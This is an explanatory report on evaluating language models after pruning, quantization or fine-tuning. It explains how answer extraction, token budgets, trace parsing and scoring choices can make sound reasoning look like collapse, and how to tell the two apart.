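# Telling broken reasoning from lost answers in language models: exact match, judge scores, embedding similarity and perplexity

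## What a wrong score can mean

A reasoning test for language models is a set of problems with known answers, most often in mathematics, science or logic. The model writes out a solution to each problem, a program reads off the answer, and the score is the share of correct answers. Researchers rely on these scores to measure how much worse a model has become after they train it further or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. A lower score may mean that the model has lost the ability to work through the problems, or that it works through them about as well as before but fails to deliver an answer that the program can read.

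Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, encountered this ambiguity after removing a single attention head from a small reasoning model. The model has 336 of these heads, which it uses to relate each word to the words before it. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. In a larger model of the same family, with 784 heads, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 1.4%.

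Mishra drew no conclusion from this result, though the obvious reading is that this head does the reasoning. The experiment used only three randomly chosen control heads per model, and removing just one of them from the larger model lowered the score by 45.4 points. Mishra also had not separated lost reasoning from a breakdown of the output or its format. The paper reports the share of responses that kept a usable format for the main experiments, but not for the single-head experiment. In the main experiments, that share fell to 56–64% under one method of choosing which heads to remove and stayed above 97% under another, with the same number of heads removed. Mishra's program for reading answers would accept the last number in a response, so a missing label alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 58 points. But a model that rambled until it reached the length limit would also have scored close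 to zero, regardless of what it had worked out along the way.

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability, which is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new examples. Pruning deletes parts of a model or sets them to zero, and these parts can be single weights, attention heads or whole layers. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16. The baseline model is the model before any of these changes, and the altered model is the same model afterwards.

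### From text to score

Suppose a test problem says that a teacher has 4 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 19, and asks how many remain. The correct answer is 29. To score a model on this problem, the test first gives it the problem with instructions, such as to finish with "Answer:" and a number. The model then generates tokens until it emits a stop signal or reaches its token budget, the largest number of tokens it may generate in one response. A parser separates the reasoning trace, the intermediate text, from the final answer, the part that the test is meant to score. Many reasoning models wrap the trace in a pair of tags, and the parser splits the text at the closing tag. An extractor then looks for the answer using a rule, such as taking the number after "Answer:". Finally, the program removes formatting such as commas or currency signs and compares the result with the known answer.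 A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes nearly the same chain and treats every step as part of the measurement. No step in the chain evaluates the reasoning. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark about systems that move from state to state, does not grade the reasoning and counts a response without a readable answer as incorrect.

A zero can therefore come from any step in producing and scoring an answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, varying only the token limit, from 8 to 1,024. The model scored 0.08% with 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens, the limit still cut off 59.2% of the responses. Parsing goes wrong when a model never writes the tag that closes its thinking section. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that five reasoning models left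 this section open in 2.8% to 6.8% of outputs under a limit of 4,096 tokens, mostly because they had begun to repeat themselves.

Extraction can move the score a long way without any change in the text. Verma froze one set of responses and applied three rules to it:

- Taking the last number anywhere gave 90.37%.
- Taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%.
- A looser search for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic.

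Such errors can affect one model in a comparison more than the other. *vSkipper* (2026) tested models that skip some of their layers to save time, and scored their answers by two rules. The strict rule required a number directly after the marker. It rejected "#### $21" because of the dollar sign, and found no usable answer in about a fifth of the baseline model's responses. The flexible rule took the last number in the response, which was 95 whenever the altered model added "Confidence: 95%" after its answer. The alteration lowered the score by 5.53 points under the flexible rule but raised it by 5.31 points under the strict rule.

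The final check can also be at fault. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of growing size, including river crossings, in which a boat ferries pairs of characters under constraints. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the program was marking models down for not solving it. A later re-test, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), confirms that the set included unsolvable puzzles.

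Some evaluations distinguish between the kinds of failure that score zero. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of compact models on mathematics, sorts them into wrong answers, extraction failures (text, but no usable answer) and hard failures (a timeout, a crash or no output), although all three count as incorrect in the accuracy figure. This sorting helps, but "wrong answer" still covers everything from one slip in a multiplication to complete nonsense.

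### Reasoning collapse and answer failure

Researchers use "reasoning collapse" to mean several things, and sometimes they mean only a drop in accuracy. *The Illusion of Thinking* uses it for accuracy falling to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain complexity. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a milder decline, from 38.7% to 27.1%, as questions combine more scientific fields. Used this way, the term doesn't help with diagnosis because it only names the drop in accuracy that needs explaining.

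Other researchers use "broken reasoning" to mean a fault in the text itself. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, describe silent divergence, in which each step looks sensible locally but the whole drifts away from the correct answer. They count incoherence, topic drift and loops among its forms. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that models trained to act over many turns can produce reasoning that is fluent and varied but no longer depends on the problem. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, use the title phrase for cases where fine-tuned models stop producing complete reasoning traces, sometimes while their answers stay correct.

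Here, reasoning collapse means a model's loss of the ability to write coherent, relevant and valid reasoning about a problem. This definition is close to that of a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026). *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* counts any response that departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness as a reasoning failure. The definition here is narrower because it covers only the reasoning trace and requires that the baseline model had the ability. Drift, loops and all-purpose templates count as collapse, but a missing trace alone does not, because it leaves no reasoning to assess.

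Reasoning collapse happens while the model is writing the trace. In an answer failure, the reasoning is sound but earns no credit. This can happen late in generation, when the model reaches the result but doesn't present it as its answer in readable form, or during scoring, when parsing, extraction or comparison misses the answer. Verma's eight-token run is neither kind of failure, because the model had no room to reason. Only a rerun with a larger budget can show how well it does.

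Answer failure can lower a score by a large amount. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on GSM8K with three styles of prompt. Under their strict scoring rule, accuracy was between 0.8% and 4.2%, and 96% to 98% of responses had no final answer that the rule could find. When they searched the full text for likely answers, accuracy rose to between 44.5% and 50.8%. More than 40 percentage points of the apparent failure therefore had to do with how the model delivered its answers. The failures on the remaining problems, roughly half of the total, are unexplained because a lenient search can also miss answers.

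The evidence for pruned models is mixed. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed increasing portions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that instruction-following declined first. With 30% removed, the model's score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while even with 50% removed it kept over half its original accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests. They suspect that much of the loss on other benchmarks comes from failing to answer in the expected form, or to answer at all. However, their knowledge and reasoning tests were question-answering sets, so the result is weak evidence about long written solutions.

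*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing layers cut average arithmetic accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and that fine-tuning raised it only to 51.1%. If the pruned models had only lost the ability to present an answer, fine-tuning should have repaired most of the damage, so the remaining 21-point loss looks like lost arithmetic skill.

A wrong score is hardest to interpret when the model finds the answer and then keeps going. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several reasoning models and examined the responses that ran through a budget of 16,384 tokens without finishing. In two of the models, after pruning removed 60% of the weights in the affected layers, about 40% of the unfinished traces on a set of competition problems already contained the correct answer. It typically appeared about an eighth of the way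 in, after which the models went on correcting and repeating themselves. On a second, harder set, quadrupling the budget rescued at most three more traces in any setting.

Such a response ends in a loop, which looks like collapse, but its reasoning may have succeeded thousands of tokens earlier. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models quantized to 2 bits, offers a workable rule based on when the loop starts. A loop that starts before any answer appears suggests the model could not find a path to one, while a later loop suggests it could not commit to the answer it had reached. By that rule, the 40% are answer failures if the steps up to the answer were sound, which the right number alone does not establish. The remaining 60% are candidates for collapse.

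### Five responses to one problem

The pencil problem illustrates the main possibilities. Suppose the model is told to end with a line containing "Answer:" and a number, and the extractor reads only that line.

| Response | Reasoning trace | Ending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Four boxes of 12 make 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. 48 − 19 = 29." | "Answer: 29" | 1 |
| B | "There are 4 × 12 = 48 pencils at first, and 48 − 19 = 29." | "So twenty-nine pencils are left." | 0 |
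| C | "We need to count the boxes, so we need to count the boxes, so we need to count the boxes…" | The token budget runs out | 0 |
| D | "There are 12 boxes, and 12 − 4 = 19. Half of the pencils are boxes, so we add 4 again." | "Answer: 29" | 1 |
| E | "Four boxes of 12 hold 4 × 12 = 46 pencils. After 19 are gone, 46 − 19 = 27 remain." | "Answer: 27" | 0 |

The scores group A with D, and B with C and E. B is an answer failure because the work is right but the extractor finds no marker. C is the clearest example of collapse. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) attributes loops like C's to a self-reinforcing process in which text the model has already generated serves as the premise for generating it again.

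D gets full marks even though its steps do not support its answer. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this hollow convergence. A model could produce only Ds without losing any points, so a steady accuracy figure does not prove that its reasoning is sound.

E is hard to classify because the plan is right and the prose is fluent, but one product is wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the term "specious reasoning" for derivations that look coherent but hide a subtle error, and these made up 57–68% of the futile reasoning it classified. A single E is an ordinary mistake that baseline models make too. But if an altered model repeatedly writes E where its baseline wrote A, its reasoning is no longer valid, and that counts as collapse even though every sentence reads well. The arithmetic losses after layer pruning may be of this kind.

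Telling the five apart takes more than one measurement, and four are in common use. Exact match is the share of responses whose extracted answer equals the known one. It is called strict exact match when the extractor reads only the prescribed place, and recovered accuracy when it searches the whole response. A judge score is a rating or label that another language model gives to the reasoning trace under a written rubric. Embedding similarity compares a response with a reference solution written by a person or the baseline model. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a text, so it is lower for text the model predicts well.

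## Collecting the outputs and checking that a reasoning trace is there

All four measurements compare an altered model with its baseline, so they depend on how the two sets of outputs were generated. The setup and the presence of a reasoning trace need checking before anyone computes a metric.

### Holding everything but the model fixed

Both models should get the same problems, with the same prompts and chat template. A chat template is the pattern of markers that wraps a conversation before the model reads it, and in some models it also opens the reasoning section. Even small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy a lot. When Verma placed the same five worked examples before each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions and changed only the order of the examples, Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

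The decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities, should match too. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and found that temperature alone could change accuracy by up to 15 points. Scores also varied with the random seed, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and varied most on the smallest sets. One of these has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on sets of that size.

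They also advise giving each model the temperature that suits it best. That is fair when comparing different models, but in a before-and-after comparison the alteration should be the only difference. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it also makes reasoning models repeat themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its greedy responses to competition problems, against 4% for the larger model that had supplied its training examples. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops. An altered model that loops only under greedy decoding does have a weakness, but its users may never encounter it. It is therefore worth running both models twice, once greedily and once at the temperature recommended for the baseline.

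Even greedy runs don't repeat exactly. Verma changed only the software component that computes attention, and the text changed on 52–55% of GSM8K prompts. With the same component, reruns differed on less than 1%. Accuracy under the two components was 90.2% and 92.6% on 256 problems, a gap easily mistaken for the effect of an alteration. Compressed models often need their own software, so the baseline should run on that software too where possible. A second run of the unaltered baseline takes little compute and shows how much difference to expect without any alteration.

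### Setting the token budget

The token budget causes the most trouble. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training reasoning models, the typical mistake is to copy a limit from a setup for models that answer directly. The reasoning model then uses up its tokens before it reaches an answer. Verma's Qwen3-8B had solved about half of GSM8K at 256 tokens, but with its thinking mode on, it scored only 8.4% at the same limit. Every response hit the limit, and the average length of the answer section was zero.

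Engineers at the cloud company Crusoe made this mistake with a baseline. In the company's report, *Preserving the trace*, Li and Debnath (2026) say they first measured a base model at about 74 on GSM8K and briefly concluded that it was mediocre at grade-school mathematics. The correct score was 96.5, and a limit of 2,048 tokens accounted for almost all of the gap. They had already written down their conclusion when rerunning the affected tests overturned it.

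An error like this is worse when it affects only one of the two models, and some alterations make that likely because they lengthen the output. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which can be compressed to save memory. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, compressed the caches of two reasoning models to a quarter of their size and ran the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The average response grew from 3,269 to 4,538 tokens in one model and from 4,410 to 7,892 in the other. At this compression, up to 79.8% of problems got longer responses than before, so a few very long outputs do not explain the averages. A token limit that fits the baseline will cut off many more of the compressed model's responses, and the resulting drop in score will look like a loss of reasoning ability.

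The remedy is to raise the token limit on a small set of trial problems until few responses are cut off and the score stops rising. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), which found 65% of responses truncated on one knowledge benchmark, suggests keeping the share below 5%. Li and Debnath use a ceiling of 2% and calibrate separately for each model and task. For a before-and-after comparison, the simplest approach is to give both models the limit needed by the model with longer responses.

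A generous token limit does little harm to a model that doesn't need it. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, only seven of 1,319 answers changed and none became correct, while the average response grew by about three tokens. A higher limit also removes failures that look like scoring faults. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated responses from 9.6% to 3.2% and the share with no extractable answer from 9.8% to 3.3%.

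Raising the token budget doesn't always reduce truncation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports similar truncation rates at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, because most responses that passed the first limit also passed the second. If truncation stays high after the budget is doubled, it reflects something about the model, and the next step is to look at what the truncated responses contain.

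### Sorting the traces

The collection script should save each response's complete raw text, its length in tokens and the reason generation stopped. Li and Debnath keep all their raw outputs so that they can correct a scoring error by reparsing the text instead of regenerating it.

A parser can then sort the responses by whether they contain a usable trace. Twist and colleagues define four categories based only on the structure of the response.

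| Category | What the response contains | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A complete, non-empty trace that the parser can separate from the answer | Whether the reasoning is any good |
| Empty | An opening and a closing tag with nothing between them | Whether the model works the problem out after the tags |
| Missing | No trace that the parser can find | Whether the model reasons in the open, or the parser has the wrong tags |
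| Truncated | A trace that begins but never properly ends | Why generation stopped, and whether the text loops |

The parser has to handle each model's conventions. Some models' chat templates supply the opening tag, so the response contains only the closing one, and a parser that looks for a pair will report the trace as missing. Twist and colleagues checked their parser by hand on 100 outputs covering all four categories and found no disagreement. A check of that size takes about an hour and should precede any claim that traces have vanished.

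Baseline outputs need sorting too. Before any fine-tuning, 27.0% of Qwen3-8B's traces on chemistry questions were truncated, and 42.6% of a Llama model's were missing. Anyone who checked only the fine-tuned models would have blamed fine-tuning for these failures.

A response is truncated if it overflows the budget or if the model emits its stop signal in the middle of the trace. Twist and colleagues found both in one fine-tuned model, Olmo-3-7B. On chemistry, 41.8% of its responses were truncated, nearly all by overflow. On GSM8K, 55.1% were truncated, but only 0.4% had overflowed. A larger budget might complete some of the chemistry responses, but it would change almost nothing on GSM8K, because the model had stopped by itself.

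### Counting loops

Overflowing responses need to be divided further into those still making progress and those stuck in a loop. Pipis and colleagues use a rule that a short script can apply: a response loops if some sequence of 30 consecutive tokens appears in it at least 20 times. If a model repeats a seven-token phrase, the same 30-token sequence recurs every seven tokens, so its twentieth appearance ends 30 + 19 × 7 = 163 tokens after the loop began. For a repeated 100-token paragraph, it ends after 1,930 tokens. With a low token limit, the rule will therefore miss loops that it would catch in a longer run.

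It also misses loops in which the wording changes. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that repeatedly made the same error in a divisibility problem, ran into a contradiction and started again. Reading a sample of the overflowing responses is the only dependable way to catch such loops at this stage. Perplexity won't flag a verbatim loop, because repeated text is easy to predict and scores low.

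Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, show what this sorting can reveal. They compressed the key-value caches of three reasoning models by several methods and examined only problems that the uncompressed model had solved, so that every failure was a new one. They divided the failures into three types:

- Repetitive failures repeat the same sequence of tokens. In one example, the model wrote sensibly for about 2,000 tokens and then factored the same number over and over.
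- Overlength failures run out of budget while the text is still fluent.
- Incorrect failures finish normally with a wrong answer.

The mix of failures depended on the compression method. Methods that delete individual tokens from the cache mostly caused repetition. A method that keeps the full cache for some attention heads and shrinks it for the rest caused more overlength failures. On a test with very long inputs, the heaviest compression lowered a Llama model's score from 49.25% to 0.0% with a token-deleting method and to 1.5% with the head-based one. These scores are nearly the same, but the first method made the model loop, while the second produced more wrong answers.

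The overlength group is the least certain of the three, because some of its responses might have reached the correct answer with more tokens. Du and colleagues stopped most responses at 8,192 tokens, and the compressed Llama model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment averaged 7,892 tokens on one of the same benchmarks. Restricting the count to problems the baseline solved also introduces a small error, because an unaltered model would fail a few of them on a second attempt, and rerunning the baseline shows how many.

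### When fine-tuning removes the trace

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* is the most detailed study of traces that disappear. Twist and colleagues studied a common situation, in which a company fine-tunes a reasoning model on questions and answers from its own field but has no record of the reasoning between them. They trained each of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B) on 2,674 chemistry questions, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The target responses gave an explanation and an answer but no tagged trace. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 256 problems each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of programming tasks, with greedy decoding and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They accepted correct answers in several formats, so strict formatting rules had little effect on the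 results.

For each model, they compared training examples that had an empty reasoning block before the response with examples that left out the reasoning tags.

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces in either format after fine-tuning, but their accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B's accuracy went from 28.9% to between 52% and 54%, so the fine-tuning would have looked successful from accuracy alone. The table gives the results on GSM8K, which none of the models were fine-tuned on. All figures are percentages, and those after fine-tuning are averages of two runs.

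| Model | Training format | Valid traces | Accuracy | Accuracy given a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 98.4 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| | Empty block | 60.2 | 79.5 | 98.4 |
| | No tags | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before fine-tuning | 99.6 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| | Empty block | 79.7 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
| | No tags | 44.9 | 41.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before fine-tuning | 93.8 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
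| | Empty block | 100.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| | No tags | 58.6 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before fine-tuning | 100.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| | Empty block | 99.8 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| | No tags | 99.4 | 92.4 | 92.5 |

The training format had a large effect, but the better format differed between models. Qwen3-8B kept its traces when the examples had no tags, while Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B kept more of theirs with the empty block. For all three models, the format that their own template produces by default did more damage on GSM8K.

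The last column gives accuracy over only the responses that contain a valid trace, which Twist and colleagues call reasoning-conditioned accuracy. They treat a falling share of valid traces with steady conditional accuracy as the sign of trace collapse, in which the model reasons less often but about as well when it does. Qwen3-8B with the empty block fits this description, and Olmo-3-7B roughly does too. In contrast, every trace from Llama-R1-8B with the empty block was valid, but accuracy fell by about 16 points. Since these traces pass the structural check, the fault must lie in their content or in how the model gets from them to an answer.

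### What the conditional figure hides

Overall accuracy is an average of the responses with a valid trace and those without, weighted by their shares. For Qwen3-8B with the empty block, in round numbers and with *x* for the accuracy without a valid trace:

0.80 = 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × *x*

This gives *x* ≈ 0.53, or 0.51 from the unrounded figures. That average doesn't show how well the model does when it skips its trace, because it combines empty traces (21.7% of responses) with truncated ones (18.2%), and these behave very differently. Olmo-3-7B had no tags in training, so its only invalid traces were truncated. Its accuracy of 41.4% equals what the valid traces alone contribute (0.449 × 0.922), which means none of its truncated responses were correct. If the same holds for Qwen3-8B, all its correct answers without a valid trace came from responses with empty traces, about 93% of which must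 have been correct.

So the 53% is an average of roughly 93% and zero. Qwen3-8B lost very little accuracy on these problems when it left the reasoning block empty. Truncation rose by 16.6 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 15.8-point fall in accuracy. A single rate of valid traces would have merged these two groups, which need different follow-ups.

The model with an empty trace may have done well because it answered easy problems directly, or because it reasoned after the tags. The chemistry examples had taught it to write an explanation before the answer, and this report counts such visible working as a reasoning trace. By contrast, when Li and Debnath fine-tuned a smaller Qwen reasoning model on the answers to 900 GSM8K problems, with no traces, its rate of valid traces fell from 100% to zero and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 34.5%. The two experiments differ in several other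 ways, but they suggest that an empty block is harmless only if the model writes its working somewhere else.

Conditional accuracy can also mislead because the responses that still have a valid trace may belong to the easier problems. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems, and the baseline gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The altered model completes a trace on all the easy problems but only ten of the hard ones, and among these its accuracy has dropped to 90% on the easy problems and 40% on the hard ones. Its conditional accuracy is (45 + 4) / 60, or 82%, which is higher than the baseline's 75% even though the altered model reasons worse on both kinds of problem. Scoring the baseline on the same 60 problems corrects for this and shows the decline, since the baseline gets 88% of them.

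There are reasons to expect this kind of selection by difficulty. In one model that Pipis and colleagues tested, greedy responses looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest, and a looping response seldom leaves a complete trace. Du and colleagues noticed that some heavily compressed models appeared to write shorter solutions largely because they solved only the easier problems. Twist and colleagues found that the same GSM8K problems kept their valid traces from one checkpoint to the next. Of the 152 problems that Qwen3-8B solved with a valid trace at the end, it had solved about 147 the same way 400 steps earlier. The steady figure therefore reflects a largely unchanged set of problems, which selection by difficulty would also produce.

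For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the distortion can only be small. The baseline cannot have scored above 100% on the surviving problems, so the altered model's 98.4% is at most 1.6 points worse. We can't conclude that the model would also reach 98% on the other problems if it wrote traces for them. The distortion can be larger on harder tests. Olmo-3-7B's conditional accuracy on chemistry rose from 28.5% to 33.6% as its valid traces fell from 83.6% to 59.2%, which could mean that it got better at chemistry or that it stopped finishing the harder questions.

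Twist and colleagues also had another language model check 100 valid GSM8K traces from Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning and 100 after. It judged 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct. This supports the view that the surviving traces are sound, but this check too covers only problems that still have a trace.

### Keeping the trace, and what a valid one is worth

The empty block is harmful because training rewards the model for reproducing it. Li and Debnath counted nine tokens in one typical training target, three of which made up the empty block. Twist and colleagues therefore tried masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the training signal. They masked either the empty block alone or the block and the prompt together. In Qwen3-8B, both versions kept valid traces above 99% on GSM8K and above 81% on chemistry, but chemistry accuracy improved less, reaching 43–45% instead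 of 54%. Masking helped Olmo-3-7B much less, and the two versions gave 69% and 53% valid traces on GSM8K. Training on traces written by a stronger model worked well for the other three models but left Olmo-3-7B with only 22% valid traces.

Li and Debnath could not reproduce the benefit on GSM8K. Masking alone left their Qwen model with no valid traces and 32.8% accuracy. The share of valid traces recovered to 99% and accuracy to 96.0% only when they also penalised the model for drifting from its original predictions. This result may be compatible with that of Twist and colleagues, because Li and Debnath trained on GSM8K itself and at ten times the learning rate. Twist and colleagues had found that the collapse is faster at higher learning rates and tends to be worst in the field the training data come from.

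The study is also limited to small models, two training runs per setting and samples of 256 problems, which leave margins of error of up to about 7 points on many of the figures. A second sample gave a similar drop in Qwen3-8B's valid traces on GSM8K, 34.0 points compared with 38.3, and a 14-billion-parameter model lost its chemistry traces in the same way. But all the tests used greedy decoding, which encourages loops, so truncation may be less common at ordinary temperatures.

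A valid trace can also contain no reasoning. On a task that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories, Li and Debnath found that masking alone gave 99.4% valid traces. But when they read the outputs, they found that 99.7% of the traces contained only the answer, which the model then repeated after the closing tag. A simple filter will catch traces that only restate the answer.

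## Scoring the final answer by exact match

Exact match is the easiest of the four measurements to run, because it needs only a program and a list of known answers. It can also reveal most answer failures by itself, as long as the same responses go through both a strict and a tolerant extractor.

### Locating, normalising and comparing

Suppose a response ends with "Answer: $1,250.00" and the known answer is 1250. The extractor first finds the "Answer:" marker and takes the text after it. If the marker occurs several times, the last occurrence is the safer choice because models often revise their answers as they go. Math-focused language models also tend to put their result in a LaTeX box. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes through these boxes from last to first, so that an early guess cannot take precedence over the final answer.

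The program then normalises the text by removing differences in notation that don't change the value. Here it strips the dollar sign, the comma and the trailing zeros, which leaves 1250. Percentages are harder to normalise because "50%" may mean 0.5 or 50, depending on the question.

The last step before scoring is to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. Comparing them as strings is enough for GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers, but it can mark a correct answer wrong when a value has several correct forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2. An equivalence checker turns both answers into mathematical expressions and uses algebra software to test whether they are equal, for instance by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero.

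*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on answer extraction and comparison. Qwen3-8B answered each MATH-500 problem eight times, with instructions to finish on an "Answer:" line. An extractor that accepted only that line, followed by a string comparison, gave a score of 18.55%. Accepting boxed answers as well raised it to 78.15%, and switching to an algebra-based checker with its own extraction rules raised it to 96.35%. The string comparison had rejected 2√2 where the key had √8, and *x*² − 2*x* + 1 where it had (*x* − 1)². Because of similar errors, *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted to Hugging Face's public leaderboard.

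An equivalence checker's results still depend on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, describes an audit that rewrote known answers in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of them. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle, so most of those failures came from normalisation rather than algebra.

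A smaller version of this audit is easy to run before scoring anything. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists forms that should count as equal, including mixed numbers and improper fractions (10 2/3 and 32/3), unsimplified fractions, and factored and expanded expressions. Rewriting a few dozen known answers in these forms and running them through the checker shows which ones it rejects.

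### Strict exact match and recovered accuracy

Strict exact match counts a correct answer only if it appears in the prescribed place and format, while recovered accuracy counts it anywhere in the response. The unreadable share is the fraction of responses in which an extractor finds no answer, so it depends on the extractor used.

Suppose an altered model responds to 200 problems. A strict extractor finds an answer in 90 of the responses, and 70 of those answers are right. It finds no answer in the other 110. A tolerant extractor recovers 100 answers from those 110 responses, and 90 of the recovered answers are right.

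| Extractor | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 20 | 110 | 35% |
| Tolerant | 160 | 30 | 10 | 80% |

The 45-point gap between the two scores is the main sign of answer failure. The 90 rescued answers were already in the text, and a model that had lost the ability to reason would seldom have produced them, so both scores fall after a reasoning collapse.

The baseline has a gap too, so the comparison should use the change in the gap. If the baseline scored 84% strictly and 88% with the tolerant extractor, the alteration lowered strict exact match by 49 points. Of those, 8 come from a drop in recovered accuracy and 41 from the gap widening from 4 points to 45. If all ten responses that are still unreadable contained correct answers, recovered accuracy after the alteration would be 85%, and the loss would be 3 points instead of 8.

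Both scores keep unreadable responses in the denominator and count them as wrong, as *PetriBench* does. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* instead excludes them from accuracy and reports the readable share separately. In the example, that would give 70 out of 90, or 78%. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, picks a random answer when the model gives none. If the 200 problems had four options each, this would credit about 27 of the 110 unreadable responses and give a score of about 49%. The same responses could therefore score 35%, 49% or 78% with a strict extractor, and a before-and-after comparison is meaningless unless both scores use the same convention.

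### Choosing a tolerant extractor

The simplest tolerant extractor takes the last number in the response. A more careful one tries several patterns in order and uses the last number only when they all fail. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) does this on GSM8K, looking first for a "####" marker, then for a box, then for "the answer is". It found no answer in fewer than 0.1% of responses. However, the last-number fallback nearly always returns something, so this low rate doesn't show that the extractor picked out the answer the model intended.

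Jo and colleagues tested how well such rules extract answers from reasoning text. On GSM8K, five reasoning models scored between 0.0% and 3.3% under the strict rule of a popular evaluation toolkit. Under the toolkit's flexible rule, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.1%, but the larger Qwen3-32B scored only 33.3%. With a longer list of accepted phrasings, the distilled model scored 83.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 89.6%. When each model restated its answer after its trace, accuracy was between 76.0% and 95.0%, and Qwen3-32B scored highest. A single tolerant rule can therefore miss most correct answers, so low recovered accuracy under one rule is weak evidence of collapse.

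On multiple-choice tests, a scorer can mistake a stray letter for an answer. *ABCD* describes a fallback in the benchmark MMLU-Pro that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J as the answer. Because "A" and "I" are also English words, this rule can find an answer in a response that never gives one.

Language models can also extract the answer, and they handle free text better than fixed patterns do. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people mark the intended answer in 1,000 multiple-choice responses, then compared those marks with the output of several extractors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect. When the prompt prescribed an answer format, fixed patterns scored 97.9 and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, scored 98.4. When the models reasoned step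 by step first, fixed patterns fell to 84.3 and xFinder to 89.7, while agreement between people was still 97.0.

Requiring a specific format makes answers easier to extract, but it may also affect the reasoning. In the same experiments, models scored 2.5 points higher on science and mathematics questions when they could answer freely. An evaluator who tightens the prompt to reduce unreadable answers should therefore rerun the baseline with the new prompt too.

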